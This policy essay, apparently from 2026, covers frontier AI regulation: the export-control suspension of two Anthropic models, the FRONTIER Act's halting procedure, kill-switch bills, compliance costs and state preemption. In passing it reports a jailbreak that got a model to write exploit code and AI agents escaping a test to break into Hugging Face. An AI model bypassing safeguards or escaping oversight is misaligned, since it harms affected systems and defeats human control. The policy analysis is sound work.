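On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

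Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

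**The legal basis** was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for a certain export. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this one was unprecedented in breadth. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, to restrict foreigners of every nationality.

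It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Commerce's rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable's customers see only its answers, not its weights. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can use those answers to distil the model's abilities into their own models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the authority plausible and the facts unclear. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chat access.

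The US government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials were worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and stood to benefit from that result. The security researcher Peter Girnus remarked that "eventually a government takes you at your word" after Anthropic had argued that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly.

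Others suspected a grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, as saying he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Because the letter was secret and gave no detailed reasons, outsiders had little basis for deciding.

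Nobody has published a measured total of the losses from the ban, so their size is uncertain. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. American security staff, like all other users, lost a tool they could use for defense, and business customers had to search their software for anything that called either model, sometimes through another supplier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated Anthropic's value after 90 days in a bad scenario at about $627 billion during the ban and about $720 billion once it ended. Those figures come from a financial model, so they are weak evidence of an actual loss.

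The suspension ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and dropped the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days by the count in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July.

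Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The promises may well be good policy, but no statute required them, and a company whose main product is switched off is in a poor position to refuse.

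### Using a law written for something else

Export law fell short on all four design questions. It let one department act in secret, without publishing its evidence or setting an expiry date, and the trigger had little to do with the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital's security team lost access. Export controls would have been even less use against the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later, because OpenAI was running them itself. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for using it.

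In the order's defence, Commerce acted within three days of the release. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials apparently feared, an awkward power would have been much better than none. That is a good reason to let the government act quickly, but the law can still require it to give written reasons and set an end date. Just Security warned that unless the government adopts broader safety rules, Commerce may have only more private letters like this one to use.

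### The FRONTIER Act's procedure

The FRONTIER Act would create a power designed for the purpose. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, it works as follows:

1. **Referral.** The process can start with the 72-hour referral that licensed assessors must make, but the Secretary of Commerce can also act without one, and against any frontier developer.
2. **Provisional order.** On a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
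3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer sees all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. **Final order.** This requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, but only on a new finding based on the facts at that point.
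5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

The deadlines put pressure on the government. If a developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and gets a decision on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. The provisional order lapses after day 45. The Secretary can't then issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order still in force, or a second provisional order on the same facts.

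Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order can apply to training and internal use as well as release, so it could have covered the prototype behind the July break-in. It can also be narrow, such as one that restricts a model only until a named safeguard is in place. By default, it extends to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the halted model's answers. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people acting together with them, so someone outside that group who has already downloaded an open-weight model could probably keep running it.

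The bill sets a fairly low standard of proof, "adequate evidence", which it doesn't define. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a supplier, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, presides over the hearing on the Secretary's own order. The court would review only whether a final order was lawful and not arbitrary, which leaves most technical judgements to the department.

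The bigger weakness is that no court could review a provisional order until a final one existed, unless the challenge was that the law itself is unconstitutional. The June suspension would have begun and ended without a judge reviewing the evidence. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was, because it would have received that evidence at a hearing and known the conditions for ending the order. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

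The bill might not have stopped Commerce from using export law. Its exclusivity clause, which binds even the President, covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could cite another ground, such as foreign access to sensitive technology, and a developer holding a letter with no detailed reasons would struggle to disprove it. Congress could close this loophole by requiring written reasons for every federal order that restricts a frontier model.

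### The rival proposals

| | Trigger | Who decides | Proof | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident that has already happened | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary's determination, with no stated standard | No limit |
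| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Not public | Not public |
| Senate talks | A model that the government judges unsafe | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not public | Not public |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July, would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. Homeland Security could order any proportionate step after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, and loss of control. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count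 as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost it $20 million a day.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presented the bill as an answer to both the Anthropic suspension and the Hugging Face break-in, but it fits neither well. The bill's list of incidents does not include a jailbreak that has hurt nobody. It also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and the July agents were taking a test. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when they escaped, but the bill may not cover the prototype anyway, because it applies to technology that companies make available to others.

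A shutdown capability would not have solved the main problem in July either, which was that OpenAI didn't realise in time what its agents were doing. It presumably could have stopped them if it had. A CyberScoop commentary also doubted that kill switches would be a simple fix.

The bill's named supporters are mostly groups that campaign for stricter AI rules, including ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. They have an interest in establishing that the government can switch off a model, though they don't sell models themselves. ControlAI's US director called the bill a step in the right direction and said more was needed on superintelligence.

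Anthropic's draft would have a judge decide before a halt rather than afterwards. A department with a grudge would have to persuade somebody independent, which is valuable after the events of June. Judges can act within hours when they have to, although few could assess a disputed jailbreak without expert help. The draft's list of risks is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's and, according to Baker Botts, omits chemical and nuclear weapons.

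Anthropic has a large interest here. It would be subject to the law, it has just lost its best models to an order it considered baseless, and it had filed confidentially to go public shortly before the order. The draft would also override some state laws, according to Reuters. These facts don't make a judge the wrong choice, and Anthropic said on the night of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process.

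The Senate negotiators would combine a duty of care with a power to block releases. A power over releases alone would not have covered OpenAI's prototype. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the negotiators had neither settled how much power the government should have nor published any text. Cruz chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department and has said he is working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who verify and test their models.

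The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, also have interests in the bill beyond the halting power. Both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which would receive every order, and the bill as introduced would displace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.

### What counts as imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This could be read broadly, to cover any risk that exists today even if the harm is years away, or narrowly, to require that the harm itself is about to happen. On the broad reading, the word "imminent" adds almost nothing. Courts usually try to give every word some effect, which favours the narrow reading. But in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the US Supreme Court read "imminent" in a hazardous-waste law to require a threat that exists now, even if its effects come later.

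Suppose testers find on Monday that an unreleased model, which has harmed nobody, can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. If only a few vetted employees have access and the weights are secure, no attack is about to happen, and an order would add little protection. If the developer plans to release the model that Friday, the danger is impending under almost any reading of the word. The Secretary could then block the release but let the safety research continue.

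A model already on sale to millions of people is a harder case. Officials will rarely know whether a customer is planning an attack, so if they had to show that an attack was about to happen, they could almost never act. For misuse, "imminent" therefore has to refer to the opportunity for an attack. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not issue an order in any of these situations, because no incident has occurred.

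Suppose the developer announces that it will publish this model's weights in twelve months, creating a risk that is certain but a year away. An order to halt the release would work as well on the last day as it would today, so there is time to argue the case properly. But the FRONTIER Act offers no slower procedure that clearly ends in a binding decision, since a developer may be free to decline its assessor's advice. The government would therefore have to use its emergency power, even though an ordinary power would suit the case better.

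Now suppose a model running without supervision is planting malware in power grids, timed to go off in a year. The harm is just as distant, but every week the model keeps running makes the malware harder to remove. Under the narrow reading, the government could not order a halt until doing so was nearly useless.

How soon a harm would occur is therefore a poor test of whether the risk is imminent. A drafter could instead define a risk as imminent if waiting for the ordinary procedure would make the harm materially harder to prevent. Under that definition, the malware would qualify immediately, while the announced release would qualify only as its date approached.

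### A lower trigger or a higher one

The case for a lower threshold is that a mistaken halt can be reversed but a mass killing can't. Commerce, for example, could give Anthropic's customers their model back. AI agents also move fast, as the three-day break-in at Hugging Face showed. A law that allows a halt only after an incident, as the Kill Switch Act does, can limit a series of attacks but can't prevent the first one.

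Serious dangers are rare, so most of the models that even careful officials halt will be safe. Suppose officials receive 100 reports of dangerous capabilities in a year, of which two are serious. If they recognise both but wrongly judge one in ten of the others to be serious, they will issue about 12 orders, 10 of them mistaken. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible, and that halting models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

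A low trigger could also discourage companies from looking for flaws, or from mentioning them to officials, because a minor finding could take a product off the market. The June order began with research by Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. A lower trigger is also easier for an administration to use against a company it dislikes.

Whether those ten mistakes are tolerable depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do. Suppose each halt costs $2 billion, for a total of $24 billion across all 12, and each of the two serious models had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the orders prevent $100 billion of expected harm, far more than they cost. If it would cost $10 billion, they prevent only $1 billion, for a net loss of $23 billion. Both catastrophes are above the billion-dollar threshold, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary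 to weigh the harm against the cost of an order.

The best approach is probably to set a low threshold for short, narrow orders and a higher one for anything longer. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this approach, but 45 days is a long time for an order to stand without review by a judge. When a federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it normally expires within 14 days. Congress could give developers a court hearing within the same period while still letting the Secretary act immediately.

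## What the rules cost and when the cost is excessive

A government will rarely need to halt a model, but developers pay to comply with the ordinary duties every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Opponents of frontier laws tend to call this cost crushing and supporters tend to call it trivial, but neither side has much data.

### Burden and excess burden

A *burden* is anything that a rule makes someone spend or give up. *Excess burden* is the part that doesn't reduce risk, or reduces it less than a lighter rule would.

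Suppose a law requires outside experts to attack a model's safeguards before release. The developer pays them $2 million, they find a way to extract instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and the developer closes the gap. The $2 million is a burden, but it is excessive only if someone could have found the same gap for less. Now suppose the developer must report one escaped AI agent to four governments, on four forms with four deadlines. If sending the same report to all four would have served just as well, the work on the other three forms is excess burden.

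Paperwork and staff are the easiest costs to count. Testing and audits cost more because they require specialists, laboratories and computing time, but those costs also appear in a company's accounts.

When rules delay a release, users go without whatever the new model would have done for them. Some research never happens because engineers are preparing for an audit instead of improving a model, or because a company decides not to publish its weights. Rules can protect incumbents if new companies can't afford to comply, and overlapping laws can make a company do the same work twice. Toner and Fist mention that companies may also have to disclose valuable details of how they train their models, or security practices that would help an attacker.

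A cost to a company isn't always a cost to society. If one developer's release is delayed by a month and its customers buy an equally good model from a rival, the rival gains the sales that the developer loses.

### The published estimates

There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act or the EU's Code of Practice costs developers.

The official figures for SB 53 cover only state spending. In August 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, partly on eight staff. The department made this estimate itself and said it could not do the work without new money. Another agency wanted $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster. In September legislators removed the bill's audit requirement and had incident reports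 go to a different agency, but the Senate's final floor analysis repeated the old figures.

That analysis also quotes the bill's sponsors, who called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." If companies already do more than the bill requires, that limits its benefit as well as its cost. The bill would mainly stop companies from abandoning those practices when a rival is about to release first.

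The most detailed estimate of developers' costs is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It estimated the cost of complying with a demanding early draft of the AI Act, using published salaries, interviews with people at AI companies and testing organisations, and costs from industries such as medical devices. The Future Society called the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the estimate included €644,000 for five extra staff to test the model for just over five months, €410,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of the €2 billion that The Future Society thought such a model would cost to build.

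The percentage understates the burden, because nearly all of the €2 billion goes on chips and other reusable hardware. If five models shared the hardware, compliance would come to about 0.3 percent of the cost of each, which is still very little. The €1.4 million estimate is doubtful because The Future Society counted only work beyond the testing that companies already did, and five people can't do much of that work in five months. For comparison, the biology trial described earlier needed 153 participants and eight weeks in a laboratory to study one step of one pathway.

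Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, gave leading language models an early version of the RAISE Act and had them estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply (Rinehart 2025, *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart took the spread as a sign that the law's cost was unpredictable, but it may only show that the estimates were guesses. They probably cover little more than paperwork, because the bill then required dangerous-capability tests and regular outside audits, which one full-time employee could hardly manage.

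In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Commerce expected at most 15 respondents, which works out to 333 hours each. Three business groups called the estimate far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. The rule never took effect, so nobody can check either figure.

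Official estimates of paperwork burdens also have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that one estimate understated the burden by as much as $270 million and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

The next table compares these figures with $500 million, the annual revenue above which a company counts as large under SB 53. It values each hour at $100.61, a lawyer's hourly wage in a Californian cost study that Rinehart used.

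| Estimate | Cost to one developer | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's reporting rule, official figure | about $34,000 a year | 0.007% |
| The same rule, critic's highest figure | $815,500 a year | 0.16% |
| Early RAISE Act, language models' highest answer | about $283,000 in the first year | 0.06% |
| Draft AI Act, model of 10^26 operations | about $1.5 million per model | 0.3% |

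Even if outside lawyers charged ten times as much per hour, every share would still be below 1 percent. The leading developers also have revenues far above $500 million. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about $3.7 billion, according to press reports, and it has grown a great deal since.

Most European government cost estimates do not cover the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission published its impact assessment in 2021, before legislators added those duties. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office, which covers "high-risk" systems such as hiring software and puts compliance at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. The Code of Practice contains no cost figure and states only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources."

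All of these estimates omit what are probably the most expensive items: the continuing outside assessments in the FRONTIER Act, security strong enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights, and delays to a model's release. The estimates are good evidence that paperwork is cheap for a frontier developer, but they are a poor guide to the total cost.

### What happened in other industries

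Economists have measured the effect of regulation on innovation more carefully elsewhere. One of the best studies is *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen. In France, a company that reaches 50 employees takes on many extra duties, such as setting up a works council. The economists found that companies usually patented more when demand in their export markets rose, but those just below 50 employees responded much less, presumably because growth would have pushed them over the threshold. The study estimates that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4 percent. The rules mainly reduced small improvements and had little effect on radical innovations.

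Frontier laws also tempt companies to stay just below a threshold, but the 5.4 percent figure doesn't apply to them. That is because very few companies anywhere are close to training a frontier model, while France has thousands with close to 50 employees.

Researchers have found larger effects from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded in 2022 that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among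 suppliers rose 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, though not in advertising.

These studies are a serious warning about broad laws such as the GDPR, which applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including one person who writes an app at home. A frontier law exempts that person, and would affect small companies mainly by raising the price of the models they build on. If ten developers with combined sales of $50 billion passed on $200 million of compliance costs, prices would rise by 0.4 percent. None of the studies counted the rules' benefits, such as better privacy, so they can't show that a rule was a mistake.

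Some scholars expect regulation to help developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that documenting safety work can reduce costs as well as risks. It reports that strict rules for aircraft software helped innovation by clarifying who would be liable for what. It also cites research on nuclear security, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that well-documented governance can reduce an operator's legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. These case studies don't show how much aviation software there would have been under lighter rules. But it is believable that documentation reduces costs in this way, at least for companies that already fear lawsuits.

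### Who can afford the rules

Large companies find fixed costs easier to bear. Spending $20 million a year on compliance takes 4 percent of revenue at a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.2 percent at one that earns $10 billion.

Size tiers are meant to deal with this, but the FRONTIER Act's tiers may work poorly for some challengers. A young company can enter the "large" tier with annual revenue of about $17 million and annual AI spending of about $333 million. The same $20 million would exceed its revenue but be only 6 percent of its AI spending. Investors who can fund the training can probably fund the compliance too, but they may still prefer to back a company that already has a compliance department.

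*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry shapes the law that regulates it for its own benefit. Toner and Fist warned in 2023 that powerful incumbents might capture frontier rules. Incumbents could press for duties that rivals can't afford, or supply most of the experts who advise the regulator. The second is hard to avoid when so few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model.

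The lobbying record gives only partial support to the first version. If SB 53 had mainly protected incumbents, their trade groups should have welcomed it, but the final floor analysis lists TechNet, the Business Software Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) as opponents. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance later supported the draft federal bill of June 2026. That draft was stricter than SB 53 in important ways, with outside audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But it would have overridden state laws on AI development, and the group apparently considered that worth the extra duties.

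An industry can also capture a law by weakening it. The late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed incident reports and cut the maximum fine fit that description better than they fit an effort to keep out start-ups.

### A break-even test

Nobody knows how much a frontier law reduces risk, but anyone can work out how much it would have to reduce risk to be worth its cost. The formula is

required cut in the yearly chance of a loss = yearly cost of the rules ÷ size of the loss.

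Suppose the rules cover ten developers and each spends $20 million a year complying, for a total of $200 million. The $20 million is an assumption, set at about thirteen times the highest estimate in the earlier table to allow for everything the estimates omit. The second column of results adds $100 million a year of public money, because the June draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. The last column also adds $2 billion a year for delay, on the assumption that each developer releases one major model a year, the rules hold it back by four weeks, and each week of delay costs society $50 million.

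| Size of the loss | Required cut, compliance only | With public spending | With delay as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 percentage points | 30 points | 230 points (impossible) |
| $100 billion | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 points | 0.03 points | 0.23 points |

The delay matters far more than the paperwork, so a legislature that wants to keep costs down should be more concerned about duties that make developers wait than about long forms. SB 53 has no waiting period, so the last column shows a risk of other designs.

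The first row shows that a law of this kind can't pay for itself by preventing losses at its own threshold of a billion dollars. It would have to cut the annual chance of such a catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which means preventing one every five years on average. The chance would have to be at least 20 percent a year to begin with, and no known AI incident has yet caused a loss that large.

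The rules are easier to justify if they prevent larger losses. Preventing one $10 billion attack like NotPetya every fifty years would cover their $200 million annual cost. On the earlier figures, a biological attack that killed a million people would cost $13.7 trillion, and a model would add 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack. The rules would break even if they removed about 7 percent of that added risk.

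The same safeguards reduce the risk of both small and large disasters, so their benefits add up. Rules would also break even if they cut the annual chance of a $1 billion loss by 5 percentage points, of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 points and of a $1 trillion loss by 0.005 points. Those cuts are worth $50 million, $100 million and $50 million a year, or $200 million in total. Because the benefits add up, and because nobody can tell in advance how large a disaster a given safeguard will prevent, there is reason to keep the statutory threshold well below the losses that justify the law.

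Critics rightly object that these probabilities are guesses. Cutting the annual probability by 0.02 percentage points means one fewer catastrophe in 5,000 years. No one could tell from any record of events whether the rules had achieved that or a cut of only 0.002 points. With the smaller cut, the rules would cost ten times what they save, assuming a catastrophe would cause a trillion dollars in losses.

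The objection counts equally against anyone who is sure that the rules prevent nothing. The test can still show what each side has to believe. Someone who thinks a trillion-dollar catastrophe is impossible, and a $100 billion one nearly impossible, should oppose a $200 million law, while anyone who accepts the figures in the biological example should support it even if it works badly.

Comparing a law's total benefits with its total costs also doesn't reveal excess burden. A law that costs $200 million and does $500 million of good passes this test, even if $40 million of the cost comes from a duty that achieves nothing. Legislators should therefore compare the benefits and costs of each duty separately, and ask whether a cheaper duty would achieve the same result.

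### Overlapping laws

Duplicated work is the clearest kind of excess burden, and industry's preferred remedy is *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. A federal *floor* overrides only weaker state laws, while a *ceiling* also overrides stricter ones. For example, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents falls between California's current limit and the one Newsom's advisers propose. A floor would override only the longer of those limits, and a ceiling would override either.

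| California's deadline | Under a federal floor of 72 hours | Under a federal ceiling of 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (current law) | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| 48 hours (proposed) | 48 hours | 72 hours |

So far the state frontier laws overlap a lot but rarely conflict. Maldonado notes that New York and Illinois both use California's definition of a frontier model, so a developer can write one framework and adapt it, although Illinois will also require audits. California's SB 53 also lets the state accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rule is at least equivalent. Maldonado expects the definitions to diverge over time, which would make the duplication worse.

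Most complaints about a patchwork concern other AI laws. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local rules. That figure measures worry rather than actual costs, and hardly any small businesses train frontier models. The broader rules can still be expensive in total. The Californian study that Rinehart used estimated that a required privacy risk assessment would cost each business $6,768 in its first year, but as many as 52,326 businesses might have to do one, for a total of $354 million. That is more than the $200 million assumed above for ten frontier developers.

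### From a ceiling to a floor

In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state AI laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), voting 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast. Supporters then asked for less, and in January 2026 the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) called for a limited period of preemption while Congress worked on a lasting framework. On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard."

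The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the preemption covered much more than the safety issues addressed by the draft's own duties.

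The FRONTIER Act's original clause was narrower. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it limited preemption to the functions the Act itself would take over. But states still could not have imposed "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, so California could not have adopted the 48-hour deadline.

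On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not yet the full text, of a revised bill that turns the clause into a minimum standard states can exceed. Lau and colleagues say the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Stronger federal duties would reduce duplication, because states would have less reason to add their own.

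### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist Trevor Wagener, claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

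The tax figure starts from a projection by Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. Wagener labels this higher path as GDP with preemption and compares it with an official baseline that lacks the gain, so he credits preemption with everything Penn Wharton expects AI to add to the economy. This is right only if AI would add nothing for ten years under state laws, but Wagener himself claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly." The extra tax would be about $56 billion if state laws held back a tenth of the gain, and less than $6 billion if they held back a hundredth.

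For the contracts, Wagener assumes that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that preemption increases its use by 20 percent. He multiplies the two to get a 3 percent saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services, or $39 billion. This is correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it, a 20 percent increase adds only 8, and the saving falls to about $16 billion. The government would save the full amount only if contractors passed all of it on.

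Six months earlier, Wagener's first version, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), had put the savings at up to $269 billion. The later version used a lower figure for productivity, which reduced the estimated saving on contracts from $65 billion to $39 billion. But it also switched to a projection in which the economic gain builds up each year, and the estimated tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. Neither version measures how much any state law slows anyone down.

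The estimate is also of little use in judging frontier laws. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, using data last updated on 10 July. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September, and New York and Illinois acted later, so the count includes none of the three states' frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling would have left most of the 131 in force.

As a rough calculation, suppose twenty states each passed a frontier law and each law cost each of ten developers an extra $1 million a year. The total would be $200 million a year, or $2 billion over a decade, which is one three-hundredth of CCIA's figure. It would also double the compliance cost in the break-even test. If the extra work did not improve safety, the added cost would be a good reason for Congress to act.

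### The states' case

The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) justified SB 53 partly by citing the "failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy." The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues similarly that the choice is between a patchwork of state laws and almost no lasting law. It adds that critics of state regulation don't try to estimate the costs they complain about. However, CCIA did try to estimate them, as described above.

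The argument is decisive against a bare moratorium, which would have removed state laws and put nothing in their place. It is weaker against the original FRONTIER Act, whose duties were stricter than California's in several respects. The states' better argument against that bill is that they can correct mistakes faster. After the Hugging Face break-in exposed the gap in SB 53's definition of an incident, Newsom's advisers took about four months to propose a fix. If federal law set a ceiling on state rules, every such fix would need an act of Congress or a federal regulation. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers have been a "backstop" while Congress stalled.

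Other good arguments for a single national rule don't depend on cost. The same model serves customers in every state, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for people who can't vote in its elections. A catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border, and federal agencies have intelligence about foreign attackers that no state has. These are reasons to pass a strong federal law, but not to bar states from going further, particularly while nobody knows which duties work.

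A federal floor can be hard to apply because it is sometimes unclear which of two laws is stricter. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline but kept its rule that a loss of control counts only when somebody is hurt, its law would require faster reporting than the federal one but cover fewer incidents. A developer could argue in court that the whole provision was weaker and therefore void. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by specifying that laws be compared duty by duty, and by requiring states to accept a federal filing wherever it contains the same facts. The developer would then write one report, and California could still ask for it a day earlier.

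## What goes wrong in hasty drafting, and how laws are kept correctable

Gaps in a law, such as a missing rule for comparing state and federal laws, often come from hasty drafting. People arguing about AI law tend to confuse haste with acting early.

A law is *early* if legislators pass it while they still know little about the danger. It is *hasty* if few people outside the sponsors' offices read the text closely, tried it on examples and had a chance to get it changed.

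| | Little scrutiny of the text | Long scrutiny of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Danger poorly understood | Colorado's AI Act (2024), signed 37 days after its introduction | The EU's AI Act (2024), which took three years |
| Danger well documented | Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act (1991) | The US acid rain programme (1990), which followed a decade of research |

Early laws and hasty laws also need different remedies. An early law mainly needs a way to change as people learn more, because an extra month of hearings won't reveal whether a model can help make a pathogen. That is why the option to repeal mattered so much in the ten-year example. A hasty law needs more people to check its wording, since waiting for better evidence about biological weapons won't fix a bad definition.

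Even a bill that has had plenty of scrutiny can contain a hastily written sentence. California legislators had worked on SB 53 for months when they added the injury condition that undermines its 24-hour emergency rule.

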